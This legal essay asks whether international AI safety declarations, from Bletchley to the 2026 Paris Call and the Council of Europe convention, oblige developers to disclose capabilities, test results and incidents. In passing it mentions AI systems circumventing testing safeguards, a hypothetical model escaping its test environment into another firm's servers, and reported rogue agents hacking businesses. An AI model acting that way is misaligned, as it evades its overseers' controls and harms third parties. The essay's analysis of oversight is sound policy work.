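# Whether International AI Safety Declarations Create Disclosure Duties for AI Developers

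## The declarations and the question of disclosure

International AI safety declarations are public statements in which governments, AI companies or both set out how companies should build and test the most capable AI systems and how states should oversee them. The series began in the autumn of 2023, when the G7 governments issued a code of conduct through their Hiroshima Process and the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The latest text is the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. The declarations deal mainly with frontier models. The Government of Canada described these in *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed present-day capabilities".

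A developer, meaning a company that trains such a model rather than only using one, knows things about it that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what it managed to do in testing, which safeguards failed, and what happened when something went wrong. Several declarations contain clauses on sharing that knowledge, but it is less clear whether these clauses place developers under a disclosure duty, meaning a legal obligation to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another named recipient. When Canada signed the Paris Call, University of Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had nothing against its contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

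### Who writes a declaration, and who signs it

An international AI safety declaration sets out shared views and intentions and is not presented as a treaty. Lawyers classify such texts as soft law, meaning written norms that are intended to guide conduct but are not legally binding.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026 and collected endorsements from other leaders. For a summit declaration, by contrast, officials of the host country usually circulate a draft, other delegations bargain over the wording, and ministers or heads of government adopt the result. On the day of the Call's launch, Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). There are more leaders than countries because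 Finland's president and prime minister both joined, as did Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission.

When heads of government declare that developers ought to test their models, the developers have promised nothing, and the governments have only expressed a wish or, at most, announced what they themselves intend to do. A company that signs makes a promise about its own conduct. If the promise is public and no law requires it, it is a voluntary commitment.

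The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced both a set of company commitments and a declaration by leaders. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies' promises, and more organisations had signed up to them by February 2025. Leaders endorsed a separate text, the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI, according to a release by the Prime Minister of Canada. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, the companies committed to developing safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer measures severe risks, sets thresholds and responds when a model reaches them. Governments agreed to identify the thresholds at which risk becomes severe. "The Seoul commitments" can therefore refer to what either group agreed, but only the companies' text contains promises by developers.

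In the Paris Call both kinds of signatory appear under one document. The Turkish news channel's report, Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), follows an announcement by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office and has the full list:

- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands;
- the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
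- four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

Global News also counts Japan among the first endorsers, probably by mistake. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists Japan, the United Kingdom, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary as attending the meeting, but none of them are on the Canadian list of signatories. Reports of these events often confuse attending with signing.

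According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made their own promises at Seoul, so the novelty lies in combining company commitments with a coordinated international response. Some companies are also committed when the government of the country where they are headquartered is not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States did not. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

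### The texts from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Text | Who adopted or signed it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code | G7 governments | Code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the UK summit | Statement by states |
| May 2024 | Seoul texts | Companies and, separately, governments | Company promises; statements by states |
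| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 61 countries at first | Statement by states |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Governments at the summit in India | Statement by states |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch | Appeal to companies, governments and UN members |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil society organisations | Joint text with promises by states and companies |

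Two of these texts are named after Paris and are easy to confuse. The first closed the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, and Canada's Prime Minister's Office issued it as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, the future of work and the environmental cost of AI, and it lists transparency as one of several qualities AI should have. China, France and India were among the first 61 countries to sign, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA*. Transformer complained at the time that the text built on none of the commitments from earlier summits.

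The second is the Paris Call of November 2026, which is narrower, concerns the safety of frontier models, and was signed by companies. In the preamble to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories name some of the earlier work they are building on: the Hiroshima Process, the companies' Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a session of the UN Security Council and the Call for Control. They do not list the Paris statement of 2025. Anyone who cites "the Paris declaration" as a developer's own promise therefore has to mean the 2026 text.

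The Call for Control and the Paris Call came seven weeks apart. Five of the six governments that signed in Paris had endorsed the Call for Control in September; France had not. The other 15 countries that endorsed the September text were not among the first signatories in Paris. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists France, the United States, China and Britain as absent from the September text.

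### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

A developer can be open about one kind of information and silent about the rest, so it helps to keep four kinds apart.

Information about capabilities describes what a model can do. For example, a developer might report that its new model can find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write working code to exploit it. Developers usually put this information in a model card (sometimes called a system card), a document released with the model that also covers its limits and safety tests.

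Known risks and test results concern the harm a model could cause and the evidence for it. Suppose a developer tests its model with the safeguards switched on, asking a hundred times for help growing a dangerous virus, and gets useful help four times. An outsider learns far more from that figure than from a statement that the company tested for biological risks.

A safety policy is information about a company rather than about any one model. For example, a developer may commit to holding back any model above a certain level of hacking skill until specified protections are in place. It can publish that policy in full without disclosing how its current model scored on tests of that skill.

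Incident disclosure means reporting a particular event. For example, if a model under test breaks out of its test environment and enters another firm's servers, the developer tells the authorities, the other firm or the public. A serious incident is one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, though the exact threshold varies between texts and laws. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders wrote about recent cases of capable systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities.

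The timing of these kinds of disclosure also differs. A developer can report capabilities and test results when it releases or upgrades a model, and it can publish or amend a policy at any time. An incident report needs to follow soon after the incident, because one that arrives a year later does little to protect others from similar harm.

The effects of disclosure depend on who receives the information as well as what it contains. Public disclosure lets customers, journalists and researchers check a company's claims, but it also reaches competitors and attackers. Disclosure to a government or an evaluator can be more detailed, because the recipient can keep the details confidential. In the virus example, the public might see the figure of four in a hundred while a government laboratory reads the answers themselves. A government can then ask for more information, commission further tests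 or revise its rules. Another developer that learns of the fault can look for it in its own models. For an independent evaluation, meaning a test by a body other than the developer, the evaluator needs access to the model, not just a document.

Disclosure to the state and disclosure to the public can exist together or separately. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* reported that an order President Biden issued in the week of the Bletchley summit required firms working on AI with security implications to disclose safety data to the US government. The order gave the public no right to see the data, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the Paris Call, according to ABC Color, developers are to inform the public about capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to open their models to qualified independent experts. Governments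 plan secure channels for whistleblowers, which would carry information from employees but would not by themselves require the company to disclose anything.

### Six questions to ask of a disclosure clause

How much a transparency clause demands depends on who must act, how strong the verb is, what the actor must disclose, to whom, by when, and with what exceptions and consequences. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that a declaration "includes transparency".

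In The Logic's paraphrase, countries at Bletchley agreed to roll out risk-based policies that include transparency and testing. On that wording, governments made the commitment, so a developer that published nothing would not have broken a promise of its own.

The verb also affects how strong a commitment is. "Will" and "commit to" announce conduct, "should" recommends it, and "work towards" or "explore" leaves room to try and fail. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes a passage urging UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which a member could arguably do by holding a meeting. The same text calls on companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", where the adjective can mislead, because the leaders were asking for testing to become mandatory and their request did not make it so. The Jakarta Post's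 *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) was therefore right to report that leaders had urged binding measures, and Hindustan Times was also right to describe the proposal as not itself a binding regulation.

A commitment can be vague or specific about what the actor must disclose and to whom. A company can honour a promise to share safety information with one paragraph on its website, but that paragraph would not satisfy a promise to deliver the results of named tests to a named agency.

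At Seoul, the governments set out to define severe-risk thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. This gives the proposals a target date, but the governments stated only an ambition to meet it.

Short qualifiers tend to create exceptions to disclosure commitments. In a Hiroshima Process text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7 governments want organisations to share evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities "as appropriate". In the Paris Call, the signatories agreed to publish "non-sensitive" test results. Both qualifiers may be sensible, since some results would help an attacker. But if developers decide what is appropriate or sensitive, they could withhold much of the information these texts cover. BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris commitments.

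For comparison, this invented clause answers all six questions: "On the day it releases a frontier model, the developer shall publish the results of the tests listed in an annex, leaving out only what the regulator agrees would assist an attacker. The regulator may fine a developer that fails to do so."

### The argument in four premises

The view that a declaration creates a disclosure duty for developers can be broken into four premises, each of which has to hold:

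1. Somebody commits to something in the text, as opposed to expressing a hope or recognising a problem.
2. The parties mean the commitment to bind in law.
3. The commitment reaches developers and not only states.
4. The commitment is definite enough that one could tell a breach from compliance.

The premises are independent, so a text can satisfy some and fail others. An ordinary treaty may satisfy the first, second and fourth but fail the third, because it binds only the states that joined it. A company's promise to publish a model card with every release satisfies the first, third and fourth, but fails the second if the company did not intend to take on a legal obligation. A contract in which a developer undertakes to be "appropriately transparent" might satisfy the first three but fail the fourth, because the phrase gives a judge no standard for assessing the developer's conduct.

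The answers to the six questions provide much of the evidence for the premises. Who must act is relevant to the first and third premises. The verb is relevant to the first. It is less reliable evidence on the second, because people also use firm verbs in promises that they do not mean to be legally binding. The content, recipient, deadline and exceptions are relevant to the fourth. A consequence for non-compliance is some evidence for the second, because parties who provide for a penalty probably expect the clause to have legal force.

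The argument is about the legal effect of a declaration on its own. A legislature can require the same disclosure by statute, a government can make it a condition of a contract, and a court can hold a company to what it told its customers. A developer may then have a duty whose wording first appeared in a declaration, but the duty comes from the statute, the contract or the law on misleading statements.

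## When an international text is legally binding, and on whom

A disclosure clause can be legally binding without binding AI developers, because international law applies mostly to states. International courts developed the relevant rules in disputes about sea borders, nuclear tests and pollution, and none has yet applied them to an AI declaration. Under these rules, a declaration might matter as a treaty, a promise by a single state, evidence of customary law, or a guide to how closely a state must supervise the companies on its territory.

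### The treaty test

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the main rules on agreements between states. Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". The hardest part to apply is "governed by international law", because states often write down an understanding that they expect each other to respect but don't want a court to enforce. Whether a text meets this condition depends on its substance and the intention it shows rather than its title.

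The November 2026 text from Paris shows why a title is a poor guide to legal force. The Élysée filed it among its press releases as a call. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same text as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), under the label "Diplomatic statement". If titles settled legal force, the same text could be binding in one country and not in another.

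The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered an even less formal document in the Aegean Sea case of 1978. Greece wanted the Court to settle its dispute with Turkey over the continental shelf, and relied on a communiqué that the two prime ministers had given to the press in Brussels in 1975. In the communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled, they stated that the Court should resolve the dispute. The judges knew of no rule that would stop a joint communiqué from being an international agreement, and examined its terms and the circumstances in which the two governments had drawn it up. Turkey had consistently spoken of going to the Court jointly, once both sides had agreed on what to ask. The judges concluded that the prime ministers had not made an unconditional commitment that let Greece sue alone, and they declined to hear the case.

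Sixteen years later, the same approach produced the opposite result in the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). The case depended on minutes that the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed at a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990. The ministers recorded that they had agreed to reaffirm earlier commitments, that the Saudi king would continue mediating until May 1991, and that the parties could then take the matter to the Court. When Qatar sued in July 1991, Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of negotiations.

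Bahrain argued that the minutes were not binding. Its foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was committing his country to a binding agreement, and that under its constitution a treaty on state territory needed a law before it could take effect. Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the minutes with the UN and had not filed them with the Arab League. The Court rejected these arguments and held, by 15 votes to 1, that the minutes created rights and obligations. The ministers had listed commitments that their governments accepted, some of which applied at once, rather than merely summarising a discussion. A minister who had signed such a text could not later say that he had meant only a political understanding. Late registration did not affect the agreement's validity either.

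Whether a government intended to be legally bound depends on what the text and its context show, so a private belief that it is signing a political document gives it little protection. A government that wants to avoid legal obligations is safer saying so in the document itself.

Leaders of 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 after two years of negotiation. In it they declared that they "will" respect one another's borders, refrain from force and respect human rights. It looks more like a treaty than the Doha minutes do, in both its solemnity and its verbs. But the signatories also asked Finland, their host, to send the text to the UN Secretary-General and say that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers the registration of treaties. Lawyers therefore generally treat it as a political document, even though governments spent the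 following years accusing one another of violating it.

A more recent case involved a declaration closer in tone to those issued at AI summits. Bolivia argued that Chile was obliged to negotiate over Bolivia's access to the Pacific, relying partly on a joint declaration that the two countries' presidents had signed at Charaña in 1975. In 2018 the Court accepted that the declaration could be a treaty if the presidents had shown an intention to be bound, but found that its language of fraternity and solidarity was that of a political document.

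A lawyer arguing that the Paris Call is a treaty could begin with the Doha minutes. National leaders, who need no special authority to bind their states, put their names to a written text. They wrote "we commit today" and described the declaration as a reflection of their commitment. If they later claimed that they had intended only a political commitment, they would face the same difficulty as the Bahraini minister.

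They committed, however, to "establishing a structured framework for cooperation", starting with a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The technical standards that "would" support it are still to come. The Doha ministers, by contrast, had settled which court could hear the dispute and from which month. The Paris text also attributes the first commitment to "policy makers, researchers and developers" rather than to states, which could be parties to a treaty. Its opening lines about shared interest and common responsibility resemble Charaña more than Doha. A court would probably find no treaty, although a firmer clause later in a declaration could be binding even if the rest is not. The Call for Control is a weaker candidate because its endorsers mainly asked other people to act.

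### Why a company's signature does not make a treaty

Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, but neither of the two Vienna conventions on treaties includes companies in its definition of a treaty. The 1969 convention applies to agreements between states. The *1986 VCLTIO* (1986) extends similar rules to treaties between states and international organisations, or between such organisations, which explains how the European Union can join a treaty.

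In 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that an oil concession Iran had granted to a foreign company was a contract, not a treaty between states. The United Kingdom had sued on behalf of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company after Iran nationalised its oil industry. It argued that the company's 1933 concession was also a treaty because the two governments had negotiated over it at the League of Nations before Iran and the company signed. The court found that the British government's part in the negotiations did not make the concession a treaty. Since a detailed agreement with signatures, payments and an arbitration clause was not a treaty, a short declaration with company names at the end is unlikely to be one.

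In 1977 an arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, held that international law could govern an oil contract between Libya and two American companies, and that the companies had a limited capacity to enforce their contractual rights under international law. A developer's lawyer therefore could not say that international law never applies to a deal between a state and a company. But the Libyan contract contained exact undertakings by both sides and clauses on the applicable law and arbitration. Dupuy did not treat it as a treaty, and his reasoning is of little use to someone who has no contract.

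Governments can make a treaty among themselves even when companies sign the same text. If a court found that the six governments had bound themselves in Paris, each would owe it to the other five to carry out its commitments. Anthropic and Mistral AI would not be parties to that treaty, even if their own promises were binding under national law.

### Why treaties usually oblige states to legislate

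Even a text that is clearly a treaty normally binds a company only through national law. When a state ratifies the treaty, it becomes obliged to the other parties to carry it out. It then passes a law that imposes duties on companies. If the legislature never passes that law, the state may be in breach of the treaty, but the company has not broken any rule.

Treaties usually create duties only for states, but governments can write them to create duties for individuals too. In a 1928 opinion on railway workers in Danzig, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, accepted that states can agree on definite rules that create rights and obligations for individuals and that national courts then apply. International criminal law similarly applies to individuals, so a soldier can commit a war crime under international law even if his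 own country does not punish it. The Dutch constitution makes treaty provisions binding on everyone once they are published, if their content allows it.

A treaty could therefore say that "every developer of a frontier model shall publish its test results within thirty days of release", and a Dutch judge might be able to apply that rule without waiting for a statute. The treaty would have to place the duty on the developer and leave nothing essential for a government to fill in. A commitment to establish a framework would not qualify, because it places no duty on the developer and leaves the essential details to the government.

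### When a state binds itself alone

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974, while the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced several times that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. They did so at press conferences, on television and before the UN General Assembly. The Court held that France had legally bound itself because people with authority to speak for it had made a definite public promise, intending to be bound. The promise was binding even though no other state had accepted it or given anything in return. Since Australia and New Zealand had obtained what they wanted, the Court ended the cases without deciding whether the tests had been lawful.

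The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew on this and later cases for its 2006 Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. Under these principles, a state can bind itself by a public declaration, oral or written, addressed to one state or to the whole world. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their states in this way. The legal effect of a declaration depends on its content, the circumstances and how other states reacted. It creates an obligation only if it is clear and specific, and in case of doubt it is interpreted narrowly. A state cannot use a declaration to impose obligations on other states without their consent, and it cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily.

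An AI declaration meets several of these criteria. Leaders with the authority to bind their countries adopt it in public, and they often address it to the world at large. Suppose a prime minister announced that from 1 March her government would publish every incident report it received from a developer. Other governments and foreign companies might plan around that promise, which would not differ much from the French one.

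The existing AI declarations are less precise than France's promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, which anyone with a radiation detector could check. A government that promises to cooperate on a framework can claim compliance after a few meetings. It is also problematic to read a joint text as a set of separate promises. Mali's president once told a news agency that his government would accept a mediation commission's decision on its border with Upper Volta even if the line ran through Bamako, the capital. In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice declined to treat this statement as binding, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. Governments that negotiate a declaration can also choose to make an ordinary agreement instead.

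The 2006 principles apply only to states. If Canada had bound itself in Paris to make developers disclose known risks and then failed to do so, France could complain. But Canada's promise would not require Cohere, a Canadian developer that also signed, to disclose anything until Canadian law changed.

### Whether repeated declarations become customary law

Customary international law can bind states that have not signed a treaty. It forms when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. States observe many rules of ceremony almost without exception, but these rules are not customary law because states follow them out of courtesy or tradition.

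The leading case is North Sea Continental Shelf, from 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line at equal distance from the nearest coasts. West Germany had signed but not ratified the 1958 convention that set out this method, so they argued that the method had become customary law and bound West Germany anyway. The judges required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states that the rule specially affected, and evidence that those states thought they had a legal obligation. Practice over a short period could be enough. But more than half of the roughly fifteen boundaries cited involved states that already belonged to the convention or soon would, so those states might have been applying the treaty. For the other boundaries, there was no evidence that states had used the method because they thought they had to.

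Declarations can serve as evidence that states believe a rule is legally binding. When the General Assembly asked the Court in 1994 whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful, opponents of the weapons pointed to a long series of resolutions, starting in 1961, that condemned their use. In its 1996 opinion, the Court accepted that a non-binding resolution can help show that a rule exists or that states are coming to believe in one. Whether it does depends on what the resolution contains and how states adopted it, and a series of resolutions can show a gradual change. But many states had voted against or abstained on several of the nuclear resolutions, and the Court found that the series did not prove a ban.

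An advocate for a customary duty of AI disclosure could cite some evidence. Governments have repeatedly raised transparency and testing since 2023, and in March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. Pressure on companies has also become more specific. According to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's digest *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the White House Super Intelligence Force called on AI companies in October 2026 to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Custom can form quickly, so three years is not necessarily too short.

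The same digest also contains evidence against the claim. A week after that appeal, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices, including reporting, for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. The United States has more of the leading developers than any other country, so it is an obvious example of a specially affected state. If its government treats reporting only as good practice, it is hard to show a general belief that international law requires states to compel it. Successive texts also do not show a growing consensus on disclosure. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call, and far fewer governments signed it than signed the broader statement of February 2025.

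National laws that require developers to report are stronger evidence of practice than summit texts. But a parliament may pass such a law only because it thinks it wise, so anyone arguing for an international duty would also need some sign that the parliament believed international law required it. Members of the European Parliament seem to see an international agreement as something still to be made. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that they passed a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, that included a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation for technologies with global security implications. This is consistent with the other evidence that no duty exists yet, but it is only modest evidence, because people sometimes ask for a treaty to write down an existing rule, and a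 parliament does not speak for a state abroad.

Even if the advocate won on every point, the resulting rule would require states to make developers disclose, and developers themselves would have no duty to do so until their governments imposed one.

### A state's duty of care over its companies

The most promising route to a legal duty does not require a binding declaration. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice delivered an advisory opinion on climate change. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but it sets out what the judges consider existing law to be. The court found that every state has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system, and must act with due diligence. A state must therefore make a serious effort with the means it has, according to a demanding standard, but does not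 have to guarantee the outcome.

The judges also addressed private companies, which produce much of the pollution. A state can breach its own duty by failing to pass the laws and take the regulatory measures needed to limit a company's emissions, even though those emissions do not count as the state's own acts.

Older cases also placed responsibility on states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to farmland in the United States caused by fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and that the state therefore had a legal duty to disclose the danger to shipping.

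Together, these cases support a serious argument for applying due diligence to AI. BetaKit describes rogue agents that have tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Suppose a government learns from a developer's test report that a model on its territory can break into hospital networks abroad, and it neither acts nor warns anyone. If the model then does so and patients die, the government knew of the danger, as Albania did, and had the power to regulate the company, as Canada did. A government that never asks developers for reports may not learn of the danger, but wilful ignorance is itself a failure of diligence. In the climate opinion, due diligence included gathering scientific information and assessing risks.

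Declarations are useful here because the judges accepted that non-binding standards can help show what a diligent state should do. A government that has publicly endorsed model testing and incident reporting would find it awkward to argue later that it could not have been expected to require them.

It is uncertain how far the climate opinion applies to AI. The judges were applying a duty developed for environmental harm, supported by decades of treaties and a scientific consensus on causes and effects that all the main participants accepted. Experts still disagree considerably about which AI risks are serious and what would reduce them. Governments also dispute whether due diligence is a binding rule for harm through computer networks. In 2015, a UN expert group included in a list of voluntary norms that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and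 some states still hold that this norm is only voluntary. A claim over physical damage, such as deaths in a foreign hospital, would probably be more likely to succeed than one over stolen files or false information.

A state could also choose how to meet its duty of diligence. It could license the most capable models, send in inspectors, or require confidential reports to a government laboratory, and any of these might satisfy the duty without public disclosure. If a state breached the duty, the injured state could demand that it stop the breach and make reparation, but could not use the duty to demand a model card from the developer.

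### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

One international text on AI clearly meets the test for a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The text has provisions on ratification, entry into force, reservations and withdrawal, which a political statement would not need. It therefore shows what a developer would owe if the second premise were not in doubt.

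Almost every operative provision begins with the words "Each Party shall". The ones closest to disclosure are these:

| Article | What each state or other party must do |
|---|---|
| 8, transparency and oversight | Have measures that ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", suited to context and risk |
| 9, accountability | Have measures that ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
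| 14, remedies | Have measures to ensure that someone documents relevant information on systems that could significantly affect human rights, gives it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected |
| 16, risk management | Have measures for finding, assessing and reducing risks, including documentation and, where appropriate, tests before first use |
| 24, reporting | Report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards |

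Article 14 comes closest to the kind of disclosure duty the summit declarations describe. It specifies a type of information and two kinds of recipient, and the information must be sufficient for affected people to contest a decision in which the system played a substantial part. But it sets no deadline, it applies only where the party's other international obligations already call for remedies, and the words "where appropriate" leave much of the communication with affected people to national choice. Its subject also differs from that of the declarations. Someone refused a benefit by an AI system may need to know how the system weighed her case, but she would have no use for the results of a test of whether the system can help people make biological weapons.

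The reporting duty in Article 24 falls on the parties to the convention, not on developers. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a forum of the member governments, on what it has done to carry out the convention.

#### Private companies and the exemptions

Governments disagreed during the negotiations over how far the convention should reach into the private sector, and settled on two rules in Article 3. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

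A developer that sells a chatbot to the public falls under the looser part of this rule. If the same company runs a system for a tax authority, the stricter part applies to that work. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. That seems plausible, because human rights treaties traditionally address what states do to people.

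The convention has three further exemptions. It does not cover matters of national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided the activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

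The research exemption matters for frontier models because much of what outsiders want to know concerns the months before release. If a developer found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, the convention would generally not apply. If the model broke out of a test and copied private data from somebody else's servers, the convention might apply under the exception for harmful testing, but the obligation would still fall on the government. Parties must exchange relevant information "as appropriate", and Article 25 extends this to risks that arise in research or in the private sector, but a government can share only what it knows.

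Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the treaty to be less effective because it exempts most private-sector activity. "Exempts" slightly overstates the legal position, since a party to the treaty has to do something about risks from private-sector activity. But the practical effect on companies may be close to an exemption, because a government could choose measures so light that a developer would hardly have to change its behaviour.

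#### Signatures, ratification and force

Signing the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence expresses support for it, but the convention fully binds a state only after ratification, the state's formal consent to be bound. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

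The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Union's ratification counts as only one of the five. It does not count towards the three, because the Union is not a member of the Council. Once three months have passed after the fifth ratification, the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. It is not in force in December 2026, because even if four more signatories had ratified at the end of October, it would have taken effect on 1 February 2027 at the earliest.

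The remaining steps can be slow. North Macedonia signed the treaty in May 2026. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that the country must now analyse its existing law and bring it into line with the treaty before ratifying. The country's justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the flexibility the treaty leaves to states.

Signing has some legal effect in the meantime. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio on the work of international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, explains this rule. Jimoh aptly calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning that governments gain a reputation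 for supporting a binding treaty before its institutions have started work. The interim duty is a weak basis for requiring disclosure. A government might breach it by deliberately making the treaty's aims impossible to achieve, but it would be hard to show that failing to require test results from developers went that far.

#### What a developer owes under it

The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so neither the US government nor a developer headquartered in California has to carry out Article 8. If the United States ratified the treaty and it came into force, the government would have to put adequate transparency requirements in place, though it could choose how to handle private companies. Until a statute or regulation followed, a customer could not use Article 8 to claim that the developer had failed to publish something.

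The second developer is Norwegian. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. This is the most that Article 3 allows a party to promise. Ukraine chose the other option, "other appropriate measures". But Norway has not ratified the convention either, and its declaration concerns what the Norwegian state will do. A Norwegian company would have to look in Norwegian law to find out which form to file and where to send it.

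The European Union, where the third developer sells its model, is the hardest case because it has ratified the convention. The Union declared that it would apply the convention to private actors by implementing its own AI Act, so any disclosure the developer owes comes from that act and would be the same without the convention. Even after the convention enters into force, it appears that a court in the Union could not bypass the act and apply Article 8 directly. EU judges have accepted since the Demirel case of 1987 that a provision in an agreement with non-member countries can take direct effect if it contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any further measure. Article 8 is an obligation to adopt further measures, so it fails that condition on its face.

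If a party adopted no measures, the other parties could raise the matter with it. Article 29 provides for negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including discussion in the Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone. Each party must also set up its own independent body to oversee compliance. National law would determine that body's powers over developers.

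## What governments' declarations ask of developers

The Council of Europe's convention addresses companies only by requiring each party to regulate them. Several declarations that governments have adopted at summits and at the UN address developers more directly. None of these declarations is likely to pass the treaty test, and no company signed them, so a developer that ignores one has not broken a promise of its own. The declarations still show how much disclosure governments have been willing to ask for, which is sometimes less than their press releases suggested.

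### Bletchley: openness about plans

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they "encourage all relevant actors" to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to detect, track and limit potentially harmful capabilities.

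"Relevant actors" includes developers, among others. The verb "encourage" is weak because it leaves the choice to those actors. The governments named no recipient, so either a page on a company's website or a private letter to a ministry would suffice. They also set no deadline or penalty.

The most important limit on the Bletchley clause is that it covers only developers' "plans". Suppose a developer plans to test every new model for its ability to attack water utilities, and one model turns out to be good at it. The clause covers the plan to test and the steps the developer would take in response, but not the result. The developer could publish its plan, keep every test score secret and still have done everything the governments encouraged.

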